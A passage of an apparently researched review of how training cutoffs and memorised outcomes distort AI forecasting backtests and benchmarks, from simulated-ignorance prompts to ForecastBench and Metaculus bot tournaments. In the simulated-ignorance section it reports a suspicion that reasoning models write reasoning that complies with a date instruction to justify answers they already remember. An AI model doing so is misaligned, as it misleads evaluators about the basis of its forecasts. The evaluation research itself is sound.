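There is some sign of a small one. A Brier score can be split into three parts:

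$$B=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures errors in calibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast. For Opus, resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034 between the two periods, as one would expect if the model had lost some memorised answers. Its overall score still improved, because reliability improved from 0.023 to 0.012 and uncertainty fell. However, the intervals for the two resolution figures overlap. Li, Li and Cong give no such breakdown for the Qwen models, whose resolution may have fallen just as much.

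They see clearer evidence of memory in heavily traded markets, which tend to be about prominent events. Every Claude model did better on the most-traded third of the earlier questions than on the least-traded third, by 0.005 to 0.026, but on the later questions every model did worse on the most-traded third, by 0.005 to 0.019. They attribute this reversal to famous events being easy to remember but hard to predict.

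Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but the larger Qwen model shows the same reversal, from 0.018 better to 0.014 worse, and it can't have memorised most of the earlier outcomes. Its swing is bigger than that of three of the four Claude models. With about 500 questions in each third, the swing for a single model has a margin of error of roughly 0.04, and only Sonnet 4.5's swing (0.045) exceeds that. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions.

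### When a memorised answer shows

Other studies find large effects. *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, reports that models did 147% better on share-price trends from before their cutoffs than on later ones, though a relative gain can look large if the later scores are close to zero. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports that the Brier scores of two models worsened by 0.13 and 0.17 at their own cutoffs, while human forecasters found the questions from before and after the cutoffs about equally hard.

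The share-price questions in *LEAF* and the betting questions of Li, Li and Cong may differ in how much there was to gain from memory. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Suppose that a model without any leaked information would forecast $p_0$, and that partial memory of the outcome $o$ pulls its forecast some fraction $w$ of the way towards the truth:

$$p=(1-w)\,p_0+w\,o$$

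The remaining error is $(1-w)$ times the original one, so the Brier score improves by

$$(p_0-o)^2-(1-w)^2(p_0-o)^2=(p_0-o)^2\,w(2-w).$$

If an event happened and the model would have given it 90% without leakage, perfect memory of the outcome improves the score by only 0.01. If the model would have given it 20%, even partial memory ($w=0.5$) improves the score by 0.48. Leakage therefore has a large effect only when the outcome was both surprising and well covered in the training text. Its average effect over thousands of easy or obscure questions can be close to zero even if it badly inflates a few dozen scores.

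The instructions probably matter too. Bhaskara and colleagues told models to use any memory of the event and gave them the closing date and rules of each Polymarket question. Their fitted line implies a Brier score of about 0.14 in the subjects that models recalled worst and about 0.05 in those they recalled best. Li, Li and Cong gave their Claude models only the question, and those models scored 0.196 to 0.220 on the earlier questions. Both studies tested Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is rough, because Bhaskara and colleagues left out sports and tested three models that Li, Li and Cong did not, but a gap this large suggests that the Claude models had retained much of the relevant information and that the question alone did not elicit it.

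*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reports similar evidence from economic forecasting. Larger open models have memorized outcomes and recall them when the prompt includes a date. However, this memory did not measurably improve skill in a test of estimating current economic figures in real time. According to the paper, comparing forecast accuracy has little power to detect memory with so few economic data points, so such audits should state the smallest effect they could have found.

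Whether accuracy drops after the cutoff can depend on the form of the question. *Test of Time* (2025) used two kinds of questions based on the same scientific papers. Accuracy mostly declined after the models' cutoffs on fill-in-the-gap questions, which copied the papers' wording, but it did not decline on multi-step problems that a language model had written from the papers. These questions tested knowledge and reasoning, not forecasting, but the form of the question could easily have the same effect when testers rewrite news as forecasting questions.

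Results for forecasts of scientific findings are mixed. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) splits 500 questions at each model's cutoff. Without web search, the Brier score was worse after the cutoff in six of nine comparisons and better in the other three, with changes ranging from 0.05 better to 0.07 worse. In *ForecastGym* (2026), there was no sign that GPT-6.1 Sol had memorized the outcomes, although OpenAI released it after every question had settled. A late release date is a reason to check for leakage, but it doesn't prove that the outcomes were in the training text.

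### Decline in the months after the cutoff

The loss of background knowledge is harder to measure than the loss of answers. If a model forecasts less accurately twelve months after its cutoff than one month after, the later questions may simply be harder. An old model and a new one can be tested on the same questions, but the new one usually reasons better. The ideal test would compare two copies of a model that differ only in how recent their training text is. Li, Li and Cong didn't attempt any version of this test. They treat all post-cutoff questions alike and list that as a limitation.

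Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, found that models did no better on questions close to their cutoffs than on distant ones. They tested 13 models, with cutoffs from December 2017 to December 2023, on FOReCAst, their benchmark of 2,256 questions from Metaculus. GPT-2, the oldest model, was right on 58% of the yes/no questions from after its cutoff in December 2017 and on 59% of those from after December 2023.

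This is weak evidence about current models. The largest models Yuan and colleagues tested are small by today's standards, and some of them could barely do the task. OLMo-7B got 21% of yes/no questions right, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. If a model doesn't use its background knowledge to answer, its accuracy won't fall as that knowledge gets old.

Daily Oracle provides better evidence because its questions cover three full years after GPT-3.5's cutoff. The model's accuracy fell from 59.4% in 2022 to 56.1% in 2024 on true/false questions and from 44.4% to 43.1% on four-option questions. This decline of one or two points a year may be partly due to differences in the questions from year to year.

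GPT-4's four-option accuracy fell faster, from 56.4% in 2023 to 51.6% in 2024, but the 2023 figure includes four months from before its cutoff. If its accuracy in those months was the same as in 2022 (66.8%), it averaged about 51% in the other eight months and did not decline further in 2024. If its accuracy had already fallen to 60% by early 2023, it averaged about 54.5% in the other months and declined by around 3 points in 2024. Either way, most of GPT-4's fall came from crossing the cutoff.

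Dai and colleagues describe the decline as smooth, which surprised them. Some of the smoothness comes from their method. They plot five-month moving averages, which spread any sudden drop over five months. They also fit straight lines to ever longer stretches of these averages, and a single sudden drop makes the fitted line steeper for several months afterward. The curves are therefore compatible with a drop at the cutoff followed by very little decay.

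Training data also becomes sparser as the cutoff approaches, which makes the drop in accuracy at the cutoff even less sharp. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were less accurate on recent medical guidelines than on older ones, with a roughly linear decline over the years and no sharp drop at the cutoff.

The accuracy of more recent models declines within months, though the evidence is thin. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested models on 302 questions with short free-text answers, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. Accuracy fell gradually from May to August 2025, as they had expected. But the test had only 94 questions for May and 47 for August, so the August figures have a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way.

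By default, Chandak and colleagues also gave the models news articles from up to a month before each question resolved. The models had equally fresh news in every month, so any decline in accuracy would have to come from older background knowledge or harder questions. Distinguishing between these two causes requires a control.

Newer models may lose accuracy faster. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites this as a finding of Zhu and colleagues, who used questions from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. If newer models remember more answers from before their cutoffs, the faster decline would mostly come from no longer having those answers for later questions. Dai and colleagues are wary of the data because the 2,769 questions are unevenly spread over time and accuracy swings widely shortly after a model's release.

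The 2026 study that comes closest to the ideal test, *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, uses Chronos models, which forecast series of numbers, rather than language models. It compares versions frozen in 2000 with versions trained on data up to the time of each forecast. Over the 288 months after the cutoff, the frozen version of the smallest model had a larger squared error than the updated version. The difference was 5.3% of the squared error of a simple historical average. It was 4.2% for the next size up, and the third size showed no clear difference. If language models behave similarly, outdated training data makes forecasts modestly less accurate, even over decades. But they may well behave differently, since a question about next month's election depends on names and events that a series of numbers doesn't contain.

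Bhaskara and colleagues' results suggest that old knowledge harms forecasts most when a model is confident in something false. The squared error of a forecast was about 0.020 higher for each of the ten most similar past questions on which the model recalled the wrong outcome, compared with recalling the right outcome but some wrong details. It was only 0.007 higher for each one the model didn't recall at all. These are correlations, and they concern false memories more than outdated ones. But a model that confidently gives last year's interest rate as the current one has much the same problem, and it would probably forecast better if it treated the current rate as unknown.

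## Experiments that tell a model to answer as of an earlier date

A backtest is uncontaminated only if its questions resolved after the model's cutoff, and few such questions exist for a new model. Even fewer are available for comparing several models, because the questions have to come after the latest of their cutoffs. One shortcut is to use older questions and tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. If this worked, testers could use decades of past events. *Hindcast* (2026), a test that replays Polymarket questions, includes such an instruction, though it also limits the models' research to a stored collection of Reddit posts.

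The most direct test of telling a model to answer as of an earlier date is *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, by Zehan Li and colleagues. They call this shortcut *simulated ignorance*, as opposed to the true ignorance of a model that never saw the outcome.

### Forecasting as if it were 1 January 2023

Zehan Li and colleagues tested nine models on two groups of Metaculus questions: 201 that resolved before the earliest model cutoff (April 2024) and 276 that resolved after the latest (January 2025). Each model answered under four conditions: with or without an instruction to answer as of 1 January 2023, before any of the questions had resolved, and with or without a request to reason step by step. A model that followed the date instruction would use no knowledge of any outcome, so it should score about as well on the earlier questions as on the later ones.

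Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. With it, Brier scores were still better on the earlier questions, by an average of 0.064 for six ordinary models and 0.086 for three *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

The nine remaining gaps average about 0.07. If that is 52% of the original gap, the original was about 0.14. That is close to the 0.13 difference between two average scores in the study, 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Zehan Li and colleagues label these as scores with the instruction, but they fit the runs without it much better. With the instruction, the score on the earlier questions was probably about 0.17.

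The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Zehan Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are more deeply embedded in the models. But based on these figures, the original gaps were about 0.11 for business and 0.17 for politics and geopolitics. Memory therefore seems to have helped a good deal in both areas, and the main difference is how well the instruction suppressed it.

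Step-by-step reasoning didn't help much. Without the date instruction, it worsened scores on the earlier questions and improved them on the later ones, perhaps because it kept the models from recalling the answer. With the instruction, it slightly widened the gap, from 0.086 to 0.097 for the reasoning models and from 0.064 to 0.067 for the others.

GPT-4o checked the written reasoning for references to anything after the instructed date. It found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models' answers. Reasoning without such references is therefore poor evidence that a forecast is free of leakage. Zehan Li and colleagues suggest that training has taught reasoning models to write arguments that comply with the date instruction in support of answers they had already learned.

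That is possible, but the reasoning models may recall more, which would give them a larger gap even if they followed the instruction equally well. The comparison also includes only three reasoning models, and the classification is debatable because it puts OpenAI's two gpt-oss models in the non-reasoning group, although OpenAI released them as reasoning models.

Individual answers can be hard to interpret. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and mentioned that the parliaments of Turkey and Hungary had ratified, which obviously breached the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, and cited only how rarely wars end within a year. Zehan Li and colleagues suspect that this kind of reasoning rationalises a known outcome, but a forecaster who didn't know the outcome could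 easily have given the same answer.

### Were the later questions just harder?

Zehan Li and colleagues used human forecasts to check whether one group of questions was harder. Metaculus users' predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. This difference of 0.011 is small compared with the models' difference of 0.07. However, both human scores are close to the uninformed score of 0.25. The users had little idea of the answers at that stage, so their scores are weak evidence of which group was harder.

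The fixed date causes a different problem, because the earlier questions resolve within about 15 months of the date the model is told to assume, and the later ones at least two years after it. Forecasting further ahead is usually harder, so some gap between the two groups could remain even if the model followed the instruction perfectly.

Comparing two models on the same questions avoids both problems. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text runs to around the end of 2024, while GPT-5.1's stops in September 2024. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On later questions, whose answers neither model's training text could include, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore did about 0.09 better on the questions its training text could cover, while GPT-5.1 did about equally well on both sets. If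 the later questions had been harder, both models would have done worse on them.

This is the strongest evidence in the study, but it comes from only two models and an unstated number of questions. The jumps at each model's own cutoff, 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2, come from the same two models, so they add little independent support. DeepSeek's jump also looks too large, and some of it is probably chance. If it starts from 0.136, the model scored about 0.31 in early 2025, worse than always saying 50% and much worse than its average of 0.23 on later questions.

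Some questions may also be in the wrong group. One of the study's examples of an outcome unknown to Gemini 2.5 Pro is whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. But the ceasefire began on 27 November 2024, before the model's January 2025 cutoff. Such errors would make the measured gap too small, because the models' training data would include some of the answers that count as unknown.

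### Why the betting questions showed no drop

Li, Li and Cong found no sharp drop at the cutoff on their Polymarket questions. They gave no date instruction, so their result should be compared with the gap of about 0.13 that *Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports without such an instruction, not the 0.07 that remained with one.

Their choice of periods explains little of the difference. Even after adjusting for later questions being easier, the estimated loss was only about 0.004, and its uncertainty range falls far short of 0.13.

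Differences between the models are also an unlikely explanation. No model appears in both studies, but all nine models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* had a gap, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models Bhaskara and colleagues tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, also recalled Polymarket outcomes when asked to.

The questions differ more. Of the 1,502 later questions in the betting study, 536 are about sports, cryptocurrency or weather, and only 98 are about politics or geopolitics. The earlier questions presumably have a similar mix. Few texts mention the price of a cryptocurrency on a particular afternoon, while thousands report that a country has joined NATO. Questions in Metaculus tournaments, even those about business, tend to be about events that matter to many people.

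The prompts may also differ in whether they included background text. Li, Li and Cong gave only the question. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Gemini's answer about the Lebanon ceasefire cited a report from 25 November 2024 that a deal was close. Either the model did not follow the instruction or the prompt included background text that mentioned the report. Background text would make it easier for a model to recognise an event and recall what happened.

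There is some evidence that the Claude models in the betting study remembered some outcomes. Li, Li and Cong measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which questions they got wrong. Between the earlier and later questions, the average correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.75 for pairs of Claude models and from 0.32 to 0.53 for pairs of one Claude and one Qwen model. It rose only from 0.51 to 0.56 for the two Qwen models, which could have known few of the outcomes in either period.

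Li, Li and Cong attribute the higher agreement to models giving similarly hedged answers about events they have no information on. If so, the Claude models had probably learned some information about the earlier events in training, and this information differed between models. Some of it may have been wrong, which would help explain why it didn't improve the average score.

The choice of questions and the lack of background text in the prompt are the most likely reasons for the different results, but neither study varied them. An experiment could easily test these by giving one set of models both kinds of question, with and without background text.

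### Knowledge that a question doesn't ask for

Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date works much better when the question asks directly about something that later changed. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to act as if their knowledge ended in a certain year. The instruction worked 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who the US president was, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to act as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 hadn't happened yet.

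Forecasts depend heavily on this indirect knowledge. A model told to answer as of a date before an election may avoid naming the winner but still give the winning party's policies a higher chance of becoming law.

Reasoning models did better in this test. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of the indirect questions, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company. The tasks differ from those in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, whose results seem to contradict these. A model can infer from the four-year cycle that the Olympics should take place in 2020. No such rule gives the likelihood of a ceasefire, and a model can't easily detect how far information about the outcome has shifted its estimate.

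The results also depend on the details of the prompt. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff in one short sentence and then recall relevant facts with their years. This raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers on the indirect questions from 51% to 66%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that long reasoning brings up later events. Even their best prompt failed on about a third of the questions, and none of the answers were probabilities.

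A date shortly before the event is especially hard to respect. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, asked for the exact dates of unforeseeable events, such as the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, while telling models to use nothing they had learned after an earlier date. They counted only events whose dates the models could recall without the restriction. The table gives the share of questions for which models still gave the correct date:

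| Model | Instructed date 7 days before the event | 30 days before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

These models are old, and newer ones may follow the instruction better. But leakage was worst for forecasts a few days or weeks ahead, which many backtests ask for. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* may understate the problem for these backtests because its fixed date is much further from most of its questions.

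Reducing leakage doesn't necessarily make a model better at simulating the past. Liu and colleagues also asked for share prices a year ahead and counted a forecast as leaked if it came within 3% of the real price. The date instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage from 87% to 7%, but the average gap between its forecasts and those of human analysts grew from $72 to $491. Gemini 1.5 Pro's leakage fell from 36% to 6%, while its average gap rose only from $78 to $85.

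### Recall of economic data

Economists have a strong reason to want backtests on old data, because new data arrive slowly. The United States publishes only four quarters of GDP growth a year, so collecting enough post-cutoff quarters to judge a forecaster would take a long time.

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested how much old data GPT-4o has memorized by giving it only the name of a statistic and a date. For 1990 to September 2023, its figures for the US unemployment rate were wrong by an average of 0.03 percentage points. For dates after its October 2023 cutoff, the average error rose to 0.26 points. For GDP growth, it rose from 0.15 to 0.95 points.

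They then told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked about GDP growth in later quarters. The table shows how often it was right about whether growth had exceeded 2.5%:

| Where the instruction appeared | Refusals | Right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 1 of 51 | 98% |
| User's message only | 32 of 50 | 67% |
| Both | 38 of 51 | 69% |

The instruction had almost no effect when it appeared only in the system prompt. Lopez-Lira and colleagues emphasise this result and contrast it with the model's 40% accuracy after its true cutoff, a period of only about five quarters. Their other two results show that the instruction can have a large effect when it appears in the user's message. But the effect is mostly that the model refuses to answer, which is useless for a backtest.

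In another test, they told GPT-4o to use nothing after the previous day and asked for the closing level of the S&P 500 share index. Its average error was 0.81%, compared with 17.2% for dates after its true cutoff. The 0.81% is weak evidence of leakage, because the index typically moves by a little under 1% a day, so a model that obeyed the instruction and remembered the previous day's close would have had a similar error. GPT-4o's answers on the direction of the move are stronger evidence, because they were right 70% of the time, far more often than anyone can predict for daily share prices.

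*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, found that memory can also contaminate a forecast in less obvious ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled unemployment and inflation well but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP growth. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 1.07 for GDP growth. Its recall of GDP was much worse than GPT-4o's, partly because Crane and colleagues asked for annualized growth for single quarters, which varies a lot.

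Statistical agencies revise GDP figures for years after first publishing them. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the first published figure, its answers resembled a blend of about two-thirds the first figure and one-third the revised one. A model told to forecast as if it were 2005 may therefore start from data that nobody had then, even if it hasn't memorized the outcome.

The model also made mistakes about which figures a forecaster would have had on a given day. Crane and colleagues asked it for the latest available release of 13 economic indicators on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator cited figures that had not yet been released. It missed figures that were already out even more often. A prompt that discouraged excessive caution improved the answers for construction spending but worsened those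 for consumer prices.

Crane and colleagues asked Claude to forecast the next quarter using only information available at the time of each forecast. For 1995 to 2019, its errors were only modestly larger than when it could use everything it knew, and they were about the same size as professional forecasters' errors, often smaller. This could mean that the model is an excellent forecaster or that it was still using what it remembered about later events.

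Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that this ambiguity is unavoidable. Let $\theta$ be the actual model and $\theta_t$ the model that the same training would have produced from text up to date $t$. For a question $Q$, a backtest needs

$$f_{\theta_t}(Q),\quad\text{but gets}\quad f_{\theta}(Q,P),$$

where $f$ is the forecast and $P$ is the instruction to ignore later information. The instruction changes the input and leaves the model's parameters as they are. A good forecast may come from skill or from memory, and a bad one may be honest or a pretence of ignorance. They prove that, without further assumptions, no set of such answers can determine what $\theta_t$ would have said.

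This is right for a single forecast, but averages can still be informative under reasonable assumptions. If the earlier and later questions are equally hard, the gap between the scores estimates the leakage, as in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether the apparent accuracy of a set of forecasts comes from memorisation.

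### The same figures with a different date

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks for leakage without comparing different questions. One of its prompts gives the date as 15 May 2005, lists the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate a year later. It tells the model not to use any knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt has the same figures and restriction but gives the date as 15 February 2030. A model that relies only on the figures and on general economics should give the same range of forecasts for both.

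One experiment collected 100 forecasts per prompt for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. None of the three models tested (Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) passed.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it forecast a number or remembered it. Kimi K2, for example, forecast an interest rate of 5.0% for May 2006, which matched the actual rate exactly. It cited the rate rises of 1994 and 1999 and assumed a quarter-point rise at each of the next eight meetings. This reasoning is sensible and refers to nothing after 2002, but it could be either a genuine forecast that happened to be right or a justification for a remembered number. Only a comparison with the 2030 prompt over many forecasts can help to distinguish the two.

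A model may fail the test without having used the outcome, if the year 2030 affects its forecasts for some other reason. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the restriction to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varying the stated date up to 2035. With some exceptions, the forecasts changed much less than they did between the real and fake dates. The test also doesn't measure how much the leakage improved the models' accuracy, which readers of a backtest need to know.

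### Models trained only on older text

Instead of telling a model to forget later events, researchers can build $\theta_t$ itself by training a model only on text from before the chosen date. Crane and colleagues cite two series of such models, one by Sarkar and one by He and colleagues, in which each model's training text ends at a known point. A tester can then forecast 2015 with a model trained on no later text.

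The main drawback of date-limited models is that they are small. Training a large model is expensive, and a backtest that covers twenty years may need a separate model for each year. Eliseev and Seleznev note that existing date-limited models are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern language models, which makes them less capable. A backtest with a small date-limited model measures how well that model forecasts, and a large commercial model could do much better or make different mistakes.

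Small models could still help to measure leakage. If one were trained on text up to 2015 and another of the same size on text up to the present, the difference in their scores on questions about 2016 would show how much the later text helps, though larger models probably memorise more.

Developers would also have to keep later knowledge out of both the training text and the post-training.

Training an existing model further to make it forget later events would cost less than training a new one from scratch. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a tester who sees only the model's answers can't tell whether it has lost the information or been trained not to reveal it.

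## Live forecasting tests and the supply of current news

Nobody knows the answers to a live test when the forecasts are made, so testers can give a model the latest news without revealing them. But the best entrants in live tests combine a model with search tools, detailed instructions and repeated forecasts, and a good score could come from any of these. To find out how far current news makes up for an old cutoff, researchers have to keep the model the same and vary the news it receives.

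### How ForecastBench produces its questions

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from datasets and half from betting and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the October 2025 version, which had 250 questions of each kind in every round. A program writes the dataset questions by filling templates with economic statistics, share prices, counts of riots and similar series. One was whether a measure of 30-year expected inflation would rise between 28 September 2025 and the same day in 2026. The market questions come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

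The benchmark has two leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard is for models without tools, extra training or elaborate set-ups. Teams on the Tournament leaderboard can use anything they like, including web search and several models at once.

Even Baseline models get some recent information. Every dataset question includes the latest value of the series, usually about ten days old, so a model with a year-old cutoff still starts from roughly the right inflation rate. Market questions depend more on what the model learned in training, because Baseline models don't see the market's forecast. Tournament models do see it, but it is also typically ten days old.

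Models from different years answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts each model's Brier score for the difficulty of the questions it answered. In October 2025 the best model on the Tournament leaderboard was GPT-4.5, at 0.101. GPT-4, which is two years older, scored 0.131. *Superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, did better than both, at 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected the best models to catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

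GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, ranked first on market questions, ahead of several newer models, partly because it copied the market prices in its instructions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Its score is therefore poor evidence of forecasting skill, but it does show how much one recent number can improve a model's forecasts.

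### Probable parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was the best, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

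The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries. These results are consistent with either equal accuracy or a modest gap, so "indistinguishable" does not mean "equal" here.

The bigger problem is that no current system has answered the same questions as the superforecasters, who last took part in 2024, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

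Market prices also complicate the comparison. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity on market questions may therefore mean only that both are about as good as the price. Dataset questions have no price to copy, but forecasters can do well on them by looking up figures and working out base rates, which suits language models.

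### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus avoids the frozen human score by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In its FutureEval tournaments, anyone can enter a *bot*, a program that uses language models to forecast automatically. According to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast 297 questions in the spring 2026 tournament, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts and had to answer in the last hour and a half, so they may have had slightly fresher news than a professional who answered on the first day.

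Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on the other questions and takes the median of their forecasts. It does the same for the professionals. If the bot team gave probability $p_b$ to what actually happened and the professionals gave it $p_h$, the bots' score on a yes/no question is

$$100\ln\frac{p_b}{p_h}.$$

A score of zero is a tie. If the professionals gave a 75% chance to an event that happened and the bots gave it 60%, the bots score about −22.

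| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The latest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. A deficit of 20.03 is like giving a 49% chance to an outcome that the professionals give 60%, while a deficit of 0.26 is like giving it 59.8%.

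The summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The interval in the table, calculated from this p-value, is about six points either way, which is wider than in the spring. So although the summer gap is smaller, it is no stronger evidence of parity than the spring gap. But the improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is much too large to be chance.

In the summer, even with the teams at parity, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The bots' performance also seems to depend on the kind of question. In the spring, the bot team lost by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but won by 3.5 on numeric questions. The samples are small, but this pattern fits with the strong results on ForecastBench's dataset questions.

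Results from open tournaments are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind specialised systems.

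Alexander also lists questions on which AI is less reliable. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Both people and models have also made poor forecasts about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, and AI solved one within months.

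### What the systems add to a bare model

The simplest bots in FutureEval are Metaculus's own. Each one searches the internet, gives the results to a model with about 30 lines of instructions, asks for five forecasts and combines them. The instructions include the question's background, the exact rules for deciding the answer, a summary of the news, today's date and a statement that the conditions for a Yes have not yet been met.

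The last two items prevent the errors that an outdated model makes on questions with a deadline. Neither requires a newer model or a search if someone has already checked the facts.

The leading systems do much more research. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, runs several searches in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, according to its maker. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, filters the results for relevance and recency, and has one model review the forecasts of several others. De Neufville describes Preseen's agent interpreting Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. But AI agents still can't read some pages that people can, especially those that rely on JavaScript.

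This extra work seems to help more than it used to. Metaculus's best simple bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in the spring of 2026. It is much less clear which part of the work helps. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers, the correlation between the number of research sources and the score was only 0.19 in the spring (p = 0.23), down from 0.42 the previous autumn. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because makers who add more sources probably take more care over everything else.

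Metaculus ran one comparison that varied only the research. In the spring tournament, eleven of its bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search set-ups, including one with no search. The two best services averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points per question, but with wide intervals (−2.0 to 9.0 for the first). The bot without research did worse than the second-best service, AskNews, but their intervals overlapped. Three of the bots that did search were more clearly behind AskNews.

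Poor search results may therefore be worse than none. But DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and even the bot without research received the question's background, which can contain much of the relevant news. The test also has little power to detect a moderate benefit, because a single bot's average score on 297 questions was uncertain by several points.

### When added articles help and when they mislead

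*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from forecasting sites, 25 in each of six subjects. The questions dated from January to July 2025, after the models' cutoffs. Each model answered each question twice, once with only the question and its creation date, and once with up to ten news snippets from before that date. The table shows the average share of correct yes/no answers across the four models.

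| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All subjects | 64% | 62% |

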